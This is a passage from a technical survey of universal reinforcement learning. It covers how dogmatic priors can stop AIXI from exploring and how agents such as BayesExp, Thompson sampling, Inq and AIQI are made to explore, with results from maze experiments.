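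In a lifetime of two steps, for example, if the agent plays 0 and then 1, the four possible keys turn this into 01, 00, 11 and 10. If it plays 1 and then 1, they turn it into 11, 10, 01 and 00. The same four sequences reach the environment with the same probabilities in both cases, so the agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does. Early observations don't help it choose later actions, because each step uses a fresh bit of the key. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

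This result is weaker than the one for the dogmatic prior. The key must be as long as the agent's life, so the new machine has no program of m bits or fewer, and the theorem stops applying if the lifetime grows while the machine stays fixed. Solomonoff's prediction method has a similar weakness over short periods. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the usual limit on errors allows the predictor to be wrong at each of the first m steps.

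### Intelligence as a matter of choice

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy π closely enough to earn almost the same reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the two policies' values may differ by up to 0.01. Rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so two policies that agree for 44 steps have values within 0.01 of each other in every environment. There are only finitely many histories of that length, and after each of them the expected reward under ξ from following π is still positive, because no finite run of zeros rules out later reward. If ε is below the smallest of these expected values, AIXI follows π for all 44 steps, even if it never receives any reward.

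This result undermines a proposed definition of intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as their definition. Leike and Hutter asked what happens if the two priors differ.

An agent that minimises reward as skilfully as AIXI maximises it has the lowest possible intelligence score. A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to that score by storing the minimiser's first actions in a table. With the dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI imitates it, so an agent can satisfy the definition of AIXI and still have nearly the lowest score, measured by the original prior.

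An even easier approach is to keep AIXI the same and change the measure. The new measure can give a weight of 0.99 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever. AIXI and every policy with the same first action then score at most 0.01, while all other policies score at least 0.99. With a suitable prior, any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score within ε of the maximum.

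AIXI's balanced Pareto optimality is equivalent to having the highest score, so it too depends on the prior. Ordinary Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it. A policy π is Pareto optimal if no rival policy is at least as good in every environment and better in one. Any rival that does better than π in one environment must choose a different action from π after some shared history. Consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so π is Pareto optimal.

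If the two policies first differ at step 10 and γ = 0.9, the rival policy loses 0.387 in this environment. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because it only has to store one finite history and one action. An agent that always pulls the arm with reward 0.3 is therefore Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, and so is an agent that acts at random according to a fixed table.

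Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies does not solve the problem, because no policy is self-optimising over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine. They accept that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only as a "relative theory".

### When the threat fails

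The theorem applies only while the agent expects more than ε from following π. If the first arm's reward fell from 0.3 to 0, AIXI's estimate of that arm's value would eventually drop below the small value of deviating. The agent would then pull the other arm, receive 0.9 and immediately discard its belief in hell. An operator could therefore correct the belief by withholding reward, but this gets harder as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.001, the agent deviates only once it expects less than about one unit of reward per thousand steps.

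Many bad policies satisfy the condition. In an MDP, AIXI can get stuck in any loop with a positive expected reward. In a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, it can follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, although random guessing would get half right.

In this last example, AIXI does succeed in sequence prediction if its horizon is a single step. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". The agent considers only the next reward. At the steps where π is about to predict the wrong bit, it learns to expect almost nothing from obeying, so it has nothing to lose by deviating. A short horizon wouldn't help in the two-arm example, because the first arm gives a reward of 0.3 at every step and ν withholds the reward starting with the deviation itself.

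Hutter's guarantee for ergodic MDPs with a growing effective horizon still holds whatever the prior's weights. It depends on both conditions. Ergodicity rules out an inescapable hell, and the growing horizon eventually makes any temporary punishment negligible. For an agent with a fixed horizon, a long but temporary hell is nearly as effective a threat as a permanent one. At γ = 0.9, a punishment lasting 44 steps removes 99% of the value of the future, and at γ = 0.99 one lasting 459 steps does the same.

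### How unnatural is the prior?

Leike and Hutter say that the universal machines behind their examples of dogmatic priors should count as unnatural, but it is harder to say what makes a machine unnatural. One proposal is to accept a universal machine only if it and some standard reference machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. A machine on which bizarre environments have very short programs might fail this test.

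Leike and Hutter worked out upper bounds on the lengths of these interpreters. In the table, U is the reference machine and K is program length on U:

| Machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

The test works against the indifference prior, which needs an interpreter of up to a million bits for a lifetime of a million steps, but it hardly affects the dogmatic prior. Running U on the dogmatic machine takes about 4 extra bits if ε = 0.1, 10 if ε = 0.001 and 20 if ε is one in a million. The number of extra bits needed to run the dogmatic machine on U depends mainly on how complicated the policy is, and "always pull the first arm" is very simple.

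For prediction alone, 4 bits make almost no difference. If a 1,000-bit program generates a sequence, switching to the dogmatic machine raises the limit on errors from 1,000 to about 1,004. In the two-arm example, the same switch can reduce an agent's reward by 0.6 at every step forever. Interpreter length is therefore a poor test of whether a machine is safe to act on. Measuring it also requires choosing a reference machine, which is the original problem.

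Markus Müller had tried to avoid choosing a reference machine in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). A universal machine that reads random bits will sometimes read an interpreter for another machine and start to imitate it. The second machine may then imitate a third, and so on. Müller hoped that this process would spend a definite share of its time on each machine, and little on unnatural ones, since these should be hard to imitate. The shares could then serve as weights. But he proved that no such stable distribution exists over all machines, although restricting the process to certain kinds of machine can remove some of the arbitrariness of that choice.

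Another approach is to look for a natural code instead of a natural machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing how to encode the machines it imitates, and that a natural code is easier to argue for. But *The Wrong Razor* (2026) reports that for a finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each one a nonzero probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. In the two-arm example, a 1-bit codeword for the punishing environment and a 4-bit codeword for ξ give weights of 0.5 and 0.0625. Each is within a factor of two of the dogmatic weights, 0.909 and 0.091, so an agent could defend its dogmatic prior as a preference for simple explanations.

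Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studied predictors that start with a weighted mixture of the priors of all universal machines, and proved that, if the weights are arbitrary, these mixtures are exactly the priors that single universal machines provide. Mixing the priors is therefore equivalent to picking one machine, and the resulting prior depends on the weights. Young takes this as a partial answer to the search for natural machines, because any useful subclass must restrict the weights.

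A prior can be symmetric between good and bad outcomes and still be dogmatic. Leike and Hutter mention a proposal by Legg and Joel Veness to choose a "symmetric" prior, under which a policy that acts at random has an intelligence of exactly ½. A prior achieves this if it gives every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which a reward of r becomes 1 − r. Each hell then has a matching heaven, but the agent's experience can rule out the heaven. Suppose the familiar arm gives a reward of 0.7 in one environment and the other arm leads to hell. In the mirror image, the familiar arm gives 0.3 and the other arm leads to heaven. The first reward of 0.7 rules out the mirror image and leaves the environment with hell.

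### Better priors and forced learning

One response to the theorem is that the fault lies in the prior rather than the agent. If 91% of those who pulled the second arm really did go to hell, it would be sensible to stay with the first. A Bayes-optimal agent with a good prior would explore exactly as much as it should, so the task is to find a prior that is good as well as universal. It might be enough to write the hypotheses as programs in an ordinary language such as LISP or C++, with no special provision for hell.

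There is some reason to think so. In an ordinary language, a program that punishes a deviation with 0 forever is about as long as one that rewards it with 1 forever. Threats and promises should then start with similar weights, whereas the dogmatic machine gives one particular threat an exceptionally high weight. But this is only an intuition about typical languages, and the symmetric prior shows how evidence can upset the balance. Nobody has proved that AIXI would avoid dogmatic behaviour in any particular language. Orseau's result also applies to every universal prior, so a better one could at best make the agent stop exploring for better reasons.

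Ignoring very unlikely outcomes would not help here, because a dogmatic prior makes hell the likely outcome of deviating. People often suggest this approach for agents whose decisions might otherwise be dominated by small chances of enormous losses. But if ε is one in a billion, an agent that ignored such small probabilities would ignore the possibility that deviating is safe.

A second response is to add a learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent's choices to make it try different actions. In the two-arm example, one forced pull of the second arm yields 0.9, which rules out ν. The agent then relies on ξ alone and can choose the better arm. This method doesn't require anyone to find the correct prior.

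It is hard to know when the phase has lasted long enough. Suppose the prior includes hypotheses under which the second arm is harmless before some step N and leads to hell from then on. Together they have ten times the weight of the truth, and each N gets a share 1/[N(N + 1)] of that weight. After 999 forced pulls, only a thousandth of it is left, so the odds against hell are 100 to 1 and the agent will keep pulling the second arm without being forced. If the prior instead puts all of that weight on N = 1,000,000, the odds after 999 pulls are still 10 to 1 in favor of hell.

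For any fixed prior, a long enough learning phase makes hypotheses of this kind negligible, because the prior's weights have a finite sum. But no single length is enough for all universal priors, so the operator has to know something about the prior to choose one. No operator would want to test some hypotheses, such as that destroying the sun will make wonderful things happen. A learning phase is therefore most useful when the prior is already reasonable enough for moderate experience to correct its errors. In a world with real traps, the operator must also know which actions are safe to force.

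A third response is that no single amount of exploration is correct for every agent. Suppose two theories of physics agree with every observation so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the world if one of them were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is, which a fixed rate of exploration doesn't take into account. A prior can also make an agent explore more after some observations than others, which a fixed rate can't do.

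This seems right, and the inequality p + qγs > s expresses the same point. The agent knows s, but p, q and h all come from its prior. The argument therefore doesn't help an agent whose prior is wrong, because the agent uses that prior to decide whether to test it. Adding exploration from outside stops imaginary hells from deterring the agent, but also exposes it to real ones. Cohen and colleagues later concluded that even asymptotic optimality "dooms an agent" where such dangers exist. The agent needs some knowledge of which traps are real, and neither universality nor a fixed exploration rate provides it.

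### Dogmatic beliefs in recent theory

Theorists still use AIXI as an ideal but now accept its dependence on the prior as a limitation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including both Legg and Hutter, write in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "automatically, or rather, implicitly". This is true if solving the trade-off means acting optimally as the report defines it, by maximizing expected reward under the prior. The agent in the two-arm example with ε = 0.1 also solves the trade-off in this sense, because it calculates that exploring is worth at most 0.091 and therefore does not explore.

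Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may in practice be more than "a theoretical nuisance". They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. Such data can correct a dogma only if they include cases where someone departed from the policy. A million records of the first arm paying 0.3 leave the odds between ν and ξ at 1 to ε, but one record of the second arm paying 0.9 is enough to decide between them.

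Dogmatic beliefs can also keep several agents in a bad arrangement. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study groups of Bayesian agents that learn about their surroundings and each other. They prove that in a general environment, any set of deterministic policies can form what economists call a subjective equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. In such an equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them. For example, suppose two agents would each earn 0.9 by trading and 0.3 by staying apart. If each is convinced that making an offer leads to 0 forever, neither makes one, so neither sees evidence against its belief.

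The result depends on the agents being uncertain about the rewards themselves. Their observations constrain their beliefs about what happens when they follow their policies, but not their beliefs about the rewards for doing something else. The result holds even though the agents give the true environment a positive prior weight.

Meulemans and colleagues focus mainly on embedded agents, which regard themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with their observations. They argue that such agents may be even more prone to dogma. An ordinary agent conforms because it believes that deviating would cause a catastrophe. An embedded agent can also treat its own action as evidence about what kind of world it lives in. If it believes that agents who deviate are mostly found in worlds with little reward, it has a reason to conform even if deviating does no harm in itself.

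## 2011 to 2026: agents made to explore whatever their prior

A forced learning phase can correct a dogmatic prior, but an operator has to decide how long it lasts. Several researchers have instead built exploration into the agent's rule for choosing actions, so that it tries neglected actions even when its prior makes them look bad. Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent explored at random, in bursts that grew longer and rarer. Later agents explore more selectively. None of these agents maximises expected reward under its prior, because each sometimes takes an action it believes is worse.

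### Optimism over a list of environments

UCB1 and R-MAX assume the best about arms and states they haven't tried enough. In 2012 Sunehag and Hutter extended this idea to any finite list of environments, whether or not they are MDPs. For deterministic environments, the agent works like this:

1. Among the environments that fit the history, it finds the one where it could get the highest value.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it.
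3. It deletes every contradicted environment and starts again.

In the two-arm example from the previous section, the first arm gives a reward of 0.3. Suppose the list has one environment where the second arm gives 0.9 and one where it leads to hell. The optimistic agent pulls the second arm, even if that arm really does lead to hell. Its rule doesn't use prior weights, so a dogmatic prior that made hell a million times more likely would have no effect on it.

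Sunehag and Hutter prove that from some step onwards this agent acts optimally. The list is finite, so there can be only finitely many deletions. After the last one, the agent receives exactly the rewards that its chosen environment predicts. That environment had the highest value on the list, and the true environment was also on the list, so the agent gets at least as much reward as it could by knowing the truth. The chosen environment may still be false, but the error no longer reduces the agent's reward, whereas the dogmatic agent loses 0.6 per step because of its permanent false belief.

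The number of poor steps is also bounded. With values scaled between 0 and 1, the agent's value is more than δ below the optimum on at most ln(1/δ)/(1 − γ) steps per environment on the list. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, that is 46 steps per environment, or about 46,000 for a list of a thousand. The bound is often far too high because it allows a separate mistake for every environment, when a single mistake can rule out many of them. In the 20-step chain, for example, one wrong action rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

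When rewards are random, the history rarely rules out an environment with certainty. The agent therefore drops an environment once the history's probability under it falls below z times its probability under the best-fitting environment, where z is a small number chosen in advance. The chance of ever dropping the true environment is less than z times the number of its rivals. With a thousand environments and z = 0.00001, that chance is under 1%. If the true environment is never dropped, the agent's value eventually gets arbitrarily close to the optimum.

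A modified version covers some infinite classes, such as all MDPs with a given number of states, but optimism fails for the class of all computable environments. Suppose that for every N the class has an environment where the second arm gives a reward of 0 before step N and 1 from then on, but the true reward is always 0. Each pull of that arm rules out the environments with N up to the current step, but in the environment with the next N, the next pull gives 1. The optimistic agent therefore keeps pulling the second arm forever.

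### Rewards for knowledge

A different approach is to reward the agent for what it learns. Laurent Orseau proposed such knowledge-seeking agents in 2011, and in 2013 Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter gave a version for environments with randomness. Its reward is the information gain, which measures how far new evidence h′ changes the agent's beliefs after a history h:

**IG = Σ w(ν | h, h′) · log₂[w(ν | h, h′)/w(ν | h)]**

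The sum runs over all environments ν, and w is the posterior weight. In the two-arm example with ε = 0.1, the agent assigns probability 0.909 to the second arm leading to hell and 0.091 to it paying 0.9. One pull of that arm reveals which is true. Finding hell would yield only 0.14 bits, because the agent expected it, while finding 0.9 would yield 3.46 bits. The knowledge seeker pulls the second arm because its expected gain is 0.44 bits, while the first arm yields nothing, since the agent already knows what it pays.

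A dogmatic prior deters AIXI from exploring by making deviation look worse than a modest but safe reward. It can't deter a knowledge seeker this way. Expected information gain is never negative and is zero for a fully predictable action, so an unexplored action can't look worse than a familiar one, whatever punishment the prior predicts.

Orseau's 2011 agents sought observations that they considered improbable, a flaw that the later version removed. A fair coin supplies one bit of surprise at every toss, so such an agent can watch it forever. The later version seeks information gain, which is zero for a coin that the agent already knows is fair. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, but noise distracts the surprise seekers in stochastic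 ones. The value here is knowledge, so this doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem, which concerns reward.

A pure knowledge seeker does not pursue reward at all, so once it has learned that the second arm yields a reward of 0.9, it has no reason to pull that arm again.

### BayesExp: exploring in bursts

In 2013, Lattimore combined the two aims in an agent called BayesExp. It normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy, but switches to the knowledge-seeking policy for one effective horizon whenever the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold. The threshold gradually falls to zero.

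The agent can't keep exploring often, because it has only a finite amount to learn. If its prior has an entropy of 10 bits, its expected gains from all bursts of exploration can't total more than 10 bits. It therefore makes fewer than 100 bursts, on average over the prior, before the threshold falls to 0.1 bits. Between bursts, it would learn little even from the most informative plan available, so its beliefs are roughly right about every course of action, including those it doesn't take. Cohen and colleagues explain that this makes BayesExp weakly asymptotically optimal.

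BayesExp isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because once it starts a burst of exploration, it always finishes it. At γ = 0.9, a burst of 44 steps covers 99% of the discounted future, and the agent ignores reward throughout. The value of its policy can therefore fall far below the optimum whenever a burst begins, no matter how long the agent has been running.

### Thompson sampling beyond bandits

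Thompson sampling explores without measuring information. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives a version for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

In the two-arm example, the agent draws hell ten times on average before it draws the environment where the second arm yields a reward of 0.9. With horizons of 44 steps, it stays on the first arm for about 440 steps and loses 264 units of reward. It then pulls the second arm and finds that it yields more. If ε were one in a million, the delay would be about 44 million steps. The dogmatic prior still delays exploration, but it no longer stops it permanently.

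Following each draw for a whole horizon matters when a discovery takes many steps. Suppose the correct environment has a posterior weight of 0.1 and its reward takes 44 steps to reach. An agent that drew again at every step would need to draw that environment 44 times in a row, with probability 10⁻⁴⁴. With one draw per horizon, the probability is 0.1.

Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the optimum goes to zero. Their proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own policy.

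1. The posterior weight of the true environment doesn't fade to zero, so the agent always has some chance of drawing it. The same holds for any false environment that keeps its weight.
2. The agent's own policy therefore includes, with some probability, the best policy for each surviving environment. It learns to predict what all these policies lead to.
3. A surviving environment must then agree closely with the truth about its own best policy and about the truly best policy.
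4. If the agent draws a false survivor, that environment rates its own best policy at least as highly as the truly best one. Both ratings are nearly correct, so the policy the agent follows is nearly optimal.

This guarantee is called asymptotic optimality in mean. The probability of a large shortfall goes to zero, but large shortfalls may still recur forever. For example, if the agent's nth draw were bad with probability 1/n, independently of the other draws, bad draws would become rarer but never stop.

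Leike and colleagues also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the agent can recover from mistakes and the discount function meets some minor conditions. They give no rate at which the shortfall shrinks, and say that a rate is probably impossible for such large classes.

### Inq and the strong standard

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues met the strong standard with Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner". Like BayesExp, Inq mixes Bayes-optimal actions with informative ones, but it decides at random, at every step. For each length m, it finds the m-step plan, or expedition, with the highest expected information gain. It also considers expeditions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

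**min{1/[m²(m + 1)], η · expected information gain}**

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. The second makes Inq more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

The proof again relies on a finite supply of information. Cohen and colleagues slightly lower the weights of complex environments, which gives the prior a finite entropy. For expeditions of m steps, they show that the expected sum over all time of the exploration probability raised to the power m + 1 is at most

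**mη · (entropy of the prior)/(prior weight of the truth).**

With a uniform prior over 1,000 environments, η = 1 and m = 1, this limit is about 6,900, using natural logarithms. The exploration probability can then be 0.1 or more on at most 690,000 steps on average. Because the sum is finite, the probability must also go to zero. The probability depends on expected information gain, so that gain must go to zero too, even for the most informative expeditions. Inq then has nearly correct beliefs about what any course of action would lead to over any fixed number of steps, and it almost always acts on them.

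Lattimore and Hutter's theorem rules out the strong standard only for deterministic policies. In their proof, they find a time after which the agent never chooses "down" three times in a row, then add a reward that it can reach only through that sequence. No such time exists for Inq, because it has a positive probability of choosing three downs as long as it has something to learn from them.

The value Inq loses by exploring also shrinks over time. Once its exploration probability has fallen to 1 in 10,000 per step, the loss is at most about 0.001 at γ = 0.9. This holds even in the middle of an expedition, because Inq never commits to finishing one.

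That is also why Inq can be extremely slow. To complete a ten-step expedition, it has to choose that expedition ten separate times, each with a probability of at most 1/1,100. The combined probability is below one in 10³⁰, although the agent may sometimes take the same actions for other reasons. The theorem puts no limit on how long Inq takes to learn anything.

It also requires a horizon that doesn't keep growing. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent can meet the strong standard without this condition. Any agent that meets the strong standard over the class of all computable environments, including Inq, is incomputable.

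### Why fading randomness is not enough

ε-greedy exploration with a slowly falling ε is simpler than Inq's rule and works as well in a bandit. But Cohen and colleagues point out that in general environments it can miss events that become rarer over time.

Suppose a button opens a door to a reward of 1 forever, but only if pressed at step 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent presses it as an experiment with probability 1/t at step t. It will press the button infinitely often, but the expected number of presses at the right steps is only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The chance that it never opens the door is 29%. If it hasn't opened the door by step 1,000, its chance of ever doing so is about 1 in 500.

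Exploring more often doesn't solve the problem. If the agent explores with probability 1/√t at step t, it has the same 29% chance of failure when the door opens only at steps 4, 16, 64 and so on. For any exploration rate that fades to zero with time, the door can open so rarely that the agent may miss every opening. Inq explores less only as it has less left to learn. If it is still unsure what the button does at step one million, the passage of time alone doesn't make it less likely to press it.

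A constant exploration rate would also work here. The agent would have the same chance at every opening, so it would eventually find the door. But it would keep taking random actions forever.

### Constant exploration without a world model

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, accept this permanent loss in exchange for a simpler agent, AIQI, which doesn't model the environment or plan ahead. It uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to forecast the total discounted reward that will follow each action if it then follows its current policy. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest forecast, and otherwise it acts at random.

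The guarantee is that, with probability 1, the agent's shortfall eventually stays at or below a chosen ε. According to Kim and Lee, no deterministic policy can achieve this for any ε below 1/4. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, their theorem requires an exploration rate of at most 0.001, forecasts of at least 66 steps and a reward scale with at least 1,000 levels.

AIQI needs random actions because its forecasts become accurate only for what it sometimes does. If it tries every action with a fixed minimum probability, it has some chance of carrying out any short plan, and its forecasts improve for all of them. That chance can be tiny. In this example the proof uses a horizon of about 38 steps, and with two actions a particular sequence of 38 random choices comes up about once in 10¹²⁵ attempts. Like Inq's, the guarantee applies in the limit, not over any realistic period.

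The agent's predictors must also include the correct one. This condition is circular because the correct forecast depends on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the predictors. One way to satisfy it is to use a reflective oracle, a known construction that gives random answers where self-reference would otherwise cause a contradiction.

AIQI also lacks one of AIXI's advantages. AIXI can take over from an agent that has explored enough and act almost optimally, in classes of environments where some policy could do so. AIQI may fail to do this because it learns what each action was worth under the previous agent's behaviour. For example, if that agent often entered a room full of rewards but never picked any up, AIQI would predict that entering the room is worthless.

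Kim and Lee apply the same method to Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI models both the environment and its own behaviour, and uses these models to estimate the value of each action instead of planning. Kim and Lee agree with an earlier criticism that the original proof of its asymptotic optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. One concerned how well-behaved the agent's estimates are for actions it doesn't take. Kim and Lee prove without these assumptions that Self-AIXI's shortfall eventually becomes small if it also takes occasional random actions.

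### The price by the agent's own standard

In the two-arm example, the agent expects 0.3 from staying and 0.082 from pulling the second arm. A rule that makes it pull the second arm therefore lowers its expected value by 73%. If the prior were right and nine in ten such worlds contained hell, agents with this rule would do much worse on average than agents that stayed.

The agent falls short of Bayes-optimality early on. Kim and Lee prove that any agent whose shortfall eventually stays below ε in every environment of a class also comes within ε of Bayes-optimality, given its current position and beliefs. Once the agent has pulled the second arm and received 0.9, its posterior no longer includes hell, so the Bayes-optimal action is also the best action in the true environment. AIXI with the dogmatic prior is Bayes-optimal from the start but never rules out hell.

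### The agents in a maze

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared approximations of several of these agents. The main test was a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent lost 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. One tile, the dispenser, looked like any other but gave 100 points with probability 0.75, so an agent that stayed there would average 75 points per step. Each agent played 50 games with γ = 0.99, planned six steps ahead and simulated 600 futures for each decision.

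Thompson sampling usually did worse than the approximation of AIXI. The related thesis, *AIXIjs*, reports that in 50 runs Thompson sampling never found the dispenser before step 50. Each environment it sampled had the dispenser on one particular tile. The agent went to that tile and waited if it was within six steps, but if it was further away, none of the agent's plans reached a reward. AIXI kept visiting new tiles because it planned with a mixture of all the possible locations. The gap narrowed when both agents planned ten steps ahead with a tenth of a second per decision, because planning with one environment takes less computation than planning with all of them. Thompson sampling still did better than Q-learning with random exploration.

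AIXI almost stopped exploring after about 150 steps, and in one 20 × 20 maze it settled on a poor dispenser and never found a better one. Its behaviour also depended on its model. With one model, it knew the maze and was unsure only where the dispenser was, while with another it had separate beliefs about every tile and so had more to learn. Aslanides and colleagues report that AIXI did significantly better with the second model. *AIXIjs* reports a lower average reward with it, because the agent sometimes left the only dispenser to look for others. In both accounts AIXI explored more with the richer model, but the effect on reward is unclear.

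The knowledge seekers behaved as the theory predicts. When one tile produced random observations, the two surprise-seeking agents stayed with it and stopped exploring, while the agent that sought information gain explored normally. In another run, the information-gain agent found the dispenser early, ignored the reward, and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440.

Cohen and colleagues tested Inq with the same software in 2019. On 10 × 10 grids, it did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On 20 × 20 grids, it did as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling, which again did poorly when it drew a dispenser location beyond its planning range.

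These results provide little evidence about bad priors, because Aslanides and colleagues gave every agent a uniform prior, under which AIXI already has good reason to explore. The planning range of six steps is also far below the effective horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99, so the comparison partly measures how each agent performs with a short-sighted planner.

### Which rewards lead to exploration?

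Many practical programs add an intrinsic reward, such as a bonus for novelty, to the reward from the environment. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, examined what agents would do if they maximised such rewards perfectly.

Under their test, a first policy explores at least as well as a second if its record of actions and observations can be converted into a substitute for the second policy's record. The substitute must have nearly the same probabilities as that record in every possible environment. The conversion may use random numbers, but not knowledge of which environment is real. In the two-arm example, no conversion can turn a record of the first arm into a record of the second.

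The main example is a machine whose alarm either rings once, at a moment the agent can't predict, or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display blank. Play doesn't reveal this, but keeps a display of random digits and colours running. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. A record from inspection can replace one from play, because anyone can generate random digits, but the reverse is impossible, because any finite silence is compatible with a later alarm. The best substitute for the missing answer is a coin toss, which gives an error of 1/2.

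| Intrinsic reward | What earns it | What the best policies do |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | Observations that have been rare so far | Skip inspection if the run lasts at least 64 steps |
| Prediction error | Observations the agent thought unlikely | Skip inspection at every discount factor |
| Empowerment | Influence of actions on a later observation | Skip inspection at every discount factor |
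| Information gain, discounted | Reduction in uncertainty | Inspect |
| Absolute change in belief, discounted | Total size of all changes in belief | Inspect, but fail in another example |

In that other example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once or only three of them, one at a time. Learning all four changes its probabilities by a total of 1.875. Learning one bit changes them by 1, so learning three in succession earns 3. An agent with this reward therefore chooses to learn less. An agent rewarded for information gain would learn all four, because that earns 4 bits instead of 3.

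Maximising information gain can also fail to make an agent explore. Without discounting, every policy in the alarm example gains the same total of two bits on average. A player who listens forever becomes ever more certain that a silent alarm will never ring, and on average learns as much as one who inspects it. Discounting favours inspection because it gives the answer sooner.

This failure requires infinitely many possible environments. Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many, a policy that explores strictly better always has higher total undiscounted information gain. The prior only has to give each environment a positive probability, so even a dogmatic prior over a finite list can't make an agent that maximizes this gain prefer the less informative policy.

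Another score covers infinite classes. It equals 1 minus a weighted sum of errors, one for each experiment in a countable list of possible experiments. Each error measures how badly a policy's record reproduces that experiment. The score always rises when exploration strictly improves, whatever the class of environments. But no algorithm can compute it in general, and a high score may be impossible to achieve. For example, if an agent can read only one of two unknown bits and chooses the first with probability s, its errors are (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second, so no policy can make both zero.

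Viteri and colleagues also computed the best three-step policies for 22 small classes of four or eight environments. They tested how well each policy's record could reproduce the hardest of 32,768 four-step experiments. Policies chosen to minimise the average error on three-step experiments did better than those that maximised the Brier gain, a quadratic measure related to information gain, in 18 classes, tied in two and did worse in two. The evidence for a practical advantage is weak, because Viteri and colleagues designed the comparison after looking at these cases, and the error-minimising policies never beat the Brier gain policies in an earlier benchmark with sixteen target experiments.

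## 2020 to 2026: the danger of trying everything, and learning from a mentor

Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling overcome a bad prior by trying actions that look bad under it, including some that really are fatal. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption about the environment, every asymptotically optimal agent, not just these three, is eventually either destroyed or unable to be destroyed. An alternative is to leave exploration to a mentor who already knows how to stay safe.

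### Why an optimal agent tries everything

The assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the real environment brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum. The agent may still keep receiving individual rewards of 1, as long as they don't fill nearly all of its effective horizon. An agent whose value did approach 1 could safely stop exploring, because it would have almost nothing left to gain.

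Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove a "Try Everything" lemma. Take any plan that a program could carry out, of any length, and any kind of situation that a program could recognise and that keeps recurring. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out the plan from that situation infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the plan is to press a button whenever a lamp is lit. The agent does this exactly seven times and never again, although the lamp keeps lighting up.
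2. A second environment is identical to the real one until the eighth press, after which every reward is 1. A program can imitate the real environment and count presses, so the second environment is computable too, and the agent must also do well there.
3. The agent never makes an eighth press, so it sees and does the same things in both environments.
4. Whenever the lamp lights up in the second environment, the best attainable value is 1, because one press leads to heaven. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays clearly below 1. Its shortfall never vanishes, so it isn't strongly optimal.

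For longer plans, the argument goes one step at a time. The agent must take the first step infinitely often, so it infinitely often reaches a point where the second step could lead to heaven, and so on.

This construction is the mirror image of the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter's agent follows a policy because it expects deviating to lead to hell, and it never tests that belief. A strongly optimal agent has to test every possible route to heaven, no matter how improbable the route is under its prior or how often similar ones have failed.

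### From trying everything to destruction

Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which trying a certain plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving the first hundred attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving the first thousand. Because it never stops trying the plan, its chance of surviving forever is zero unless the situation stops recurring.

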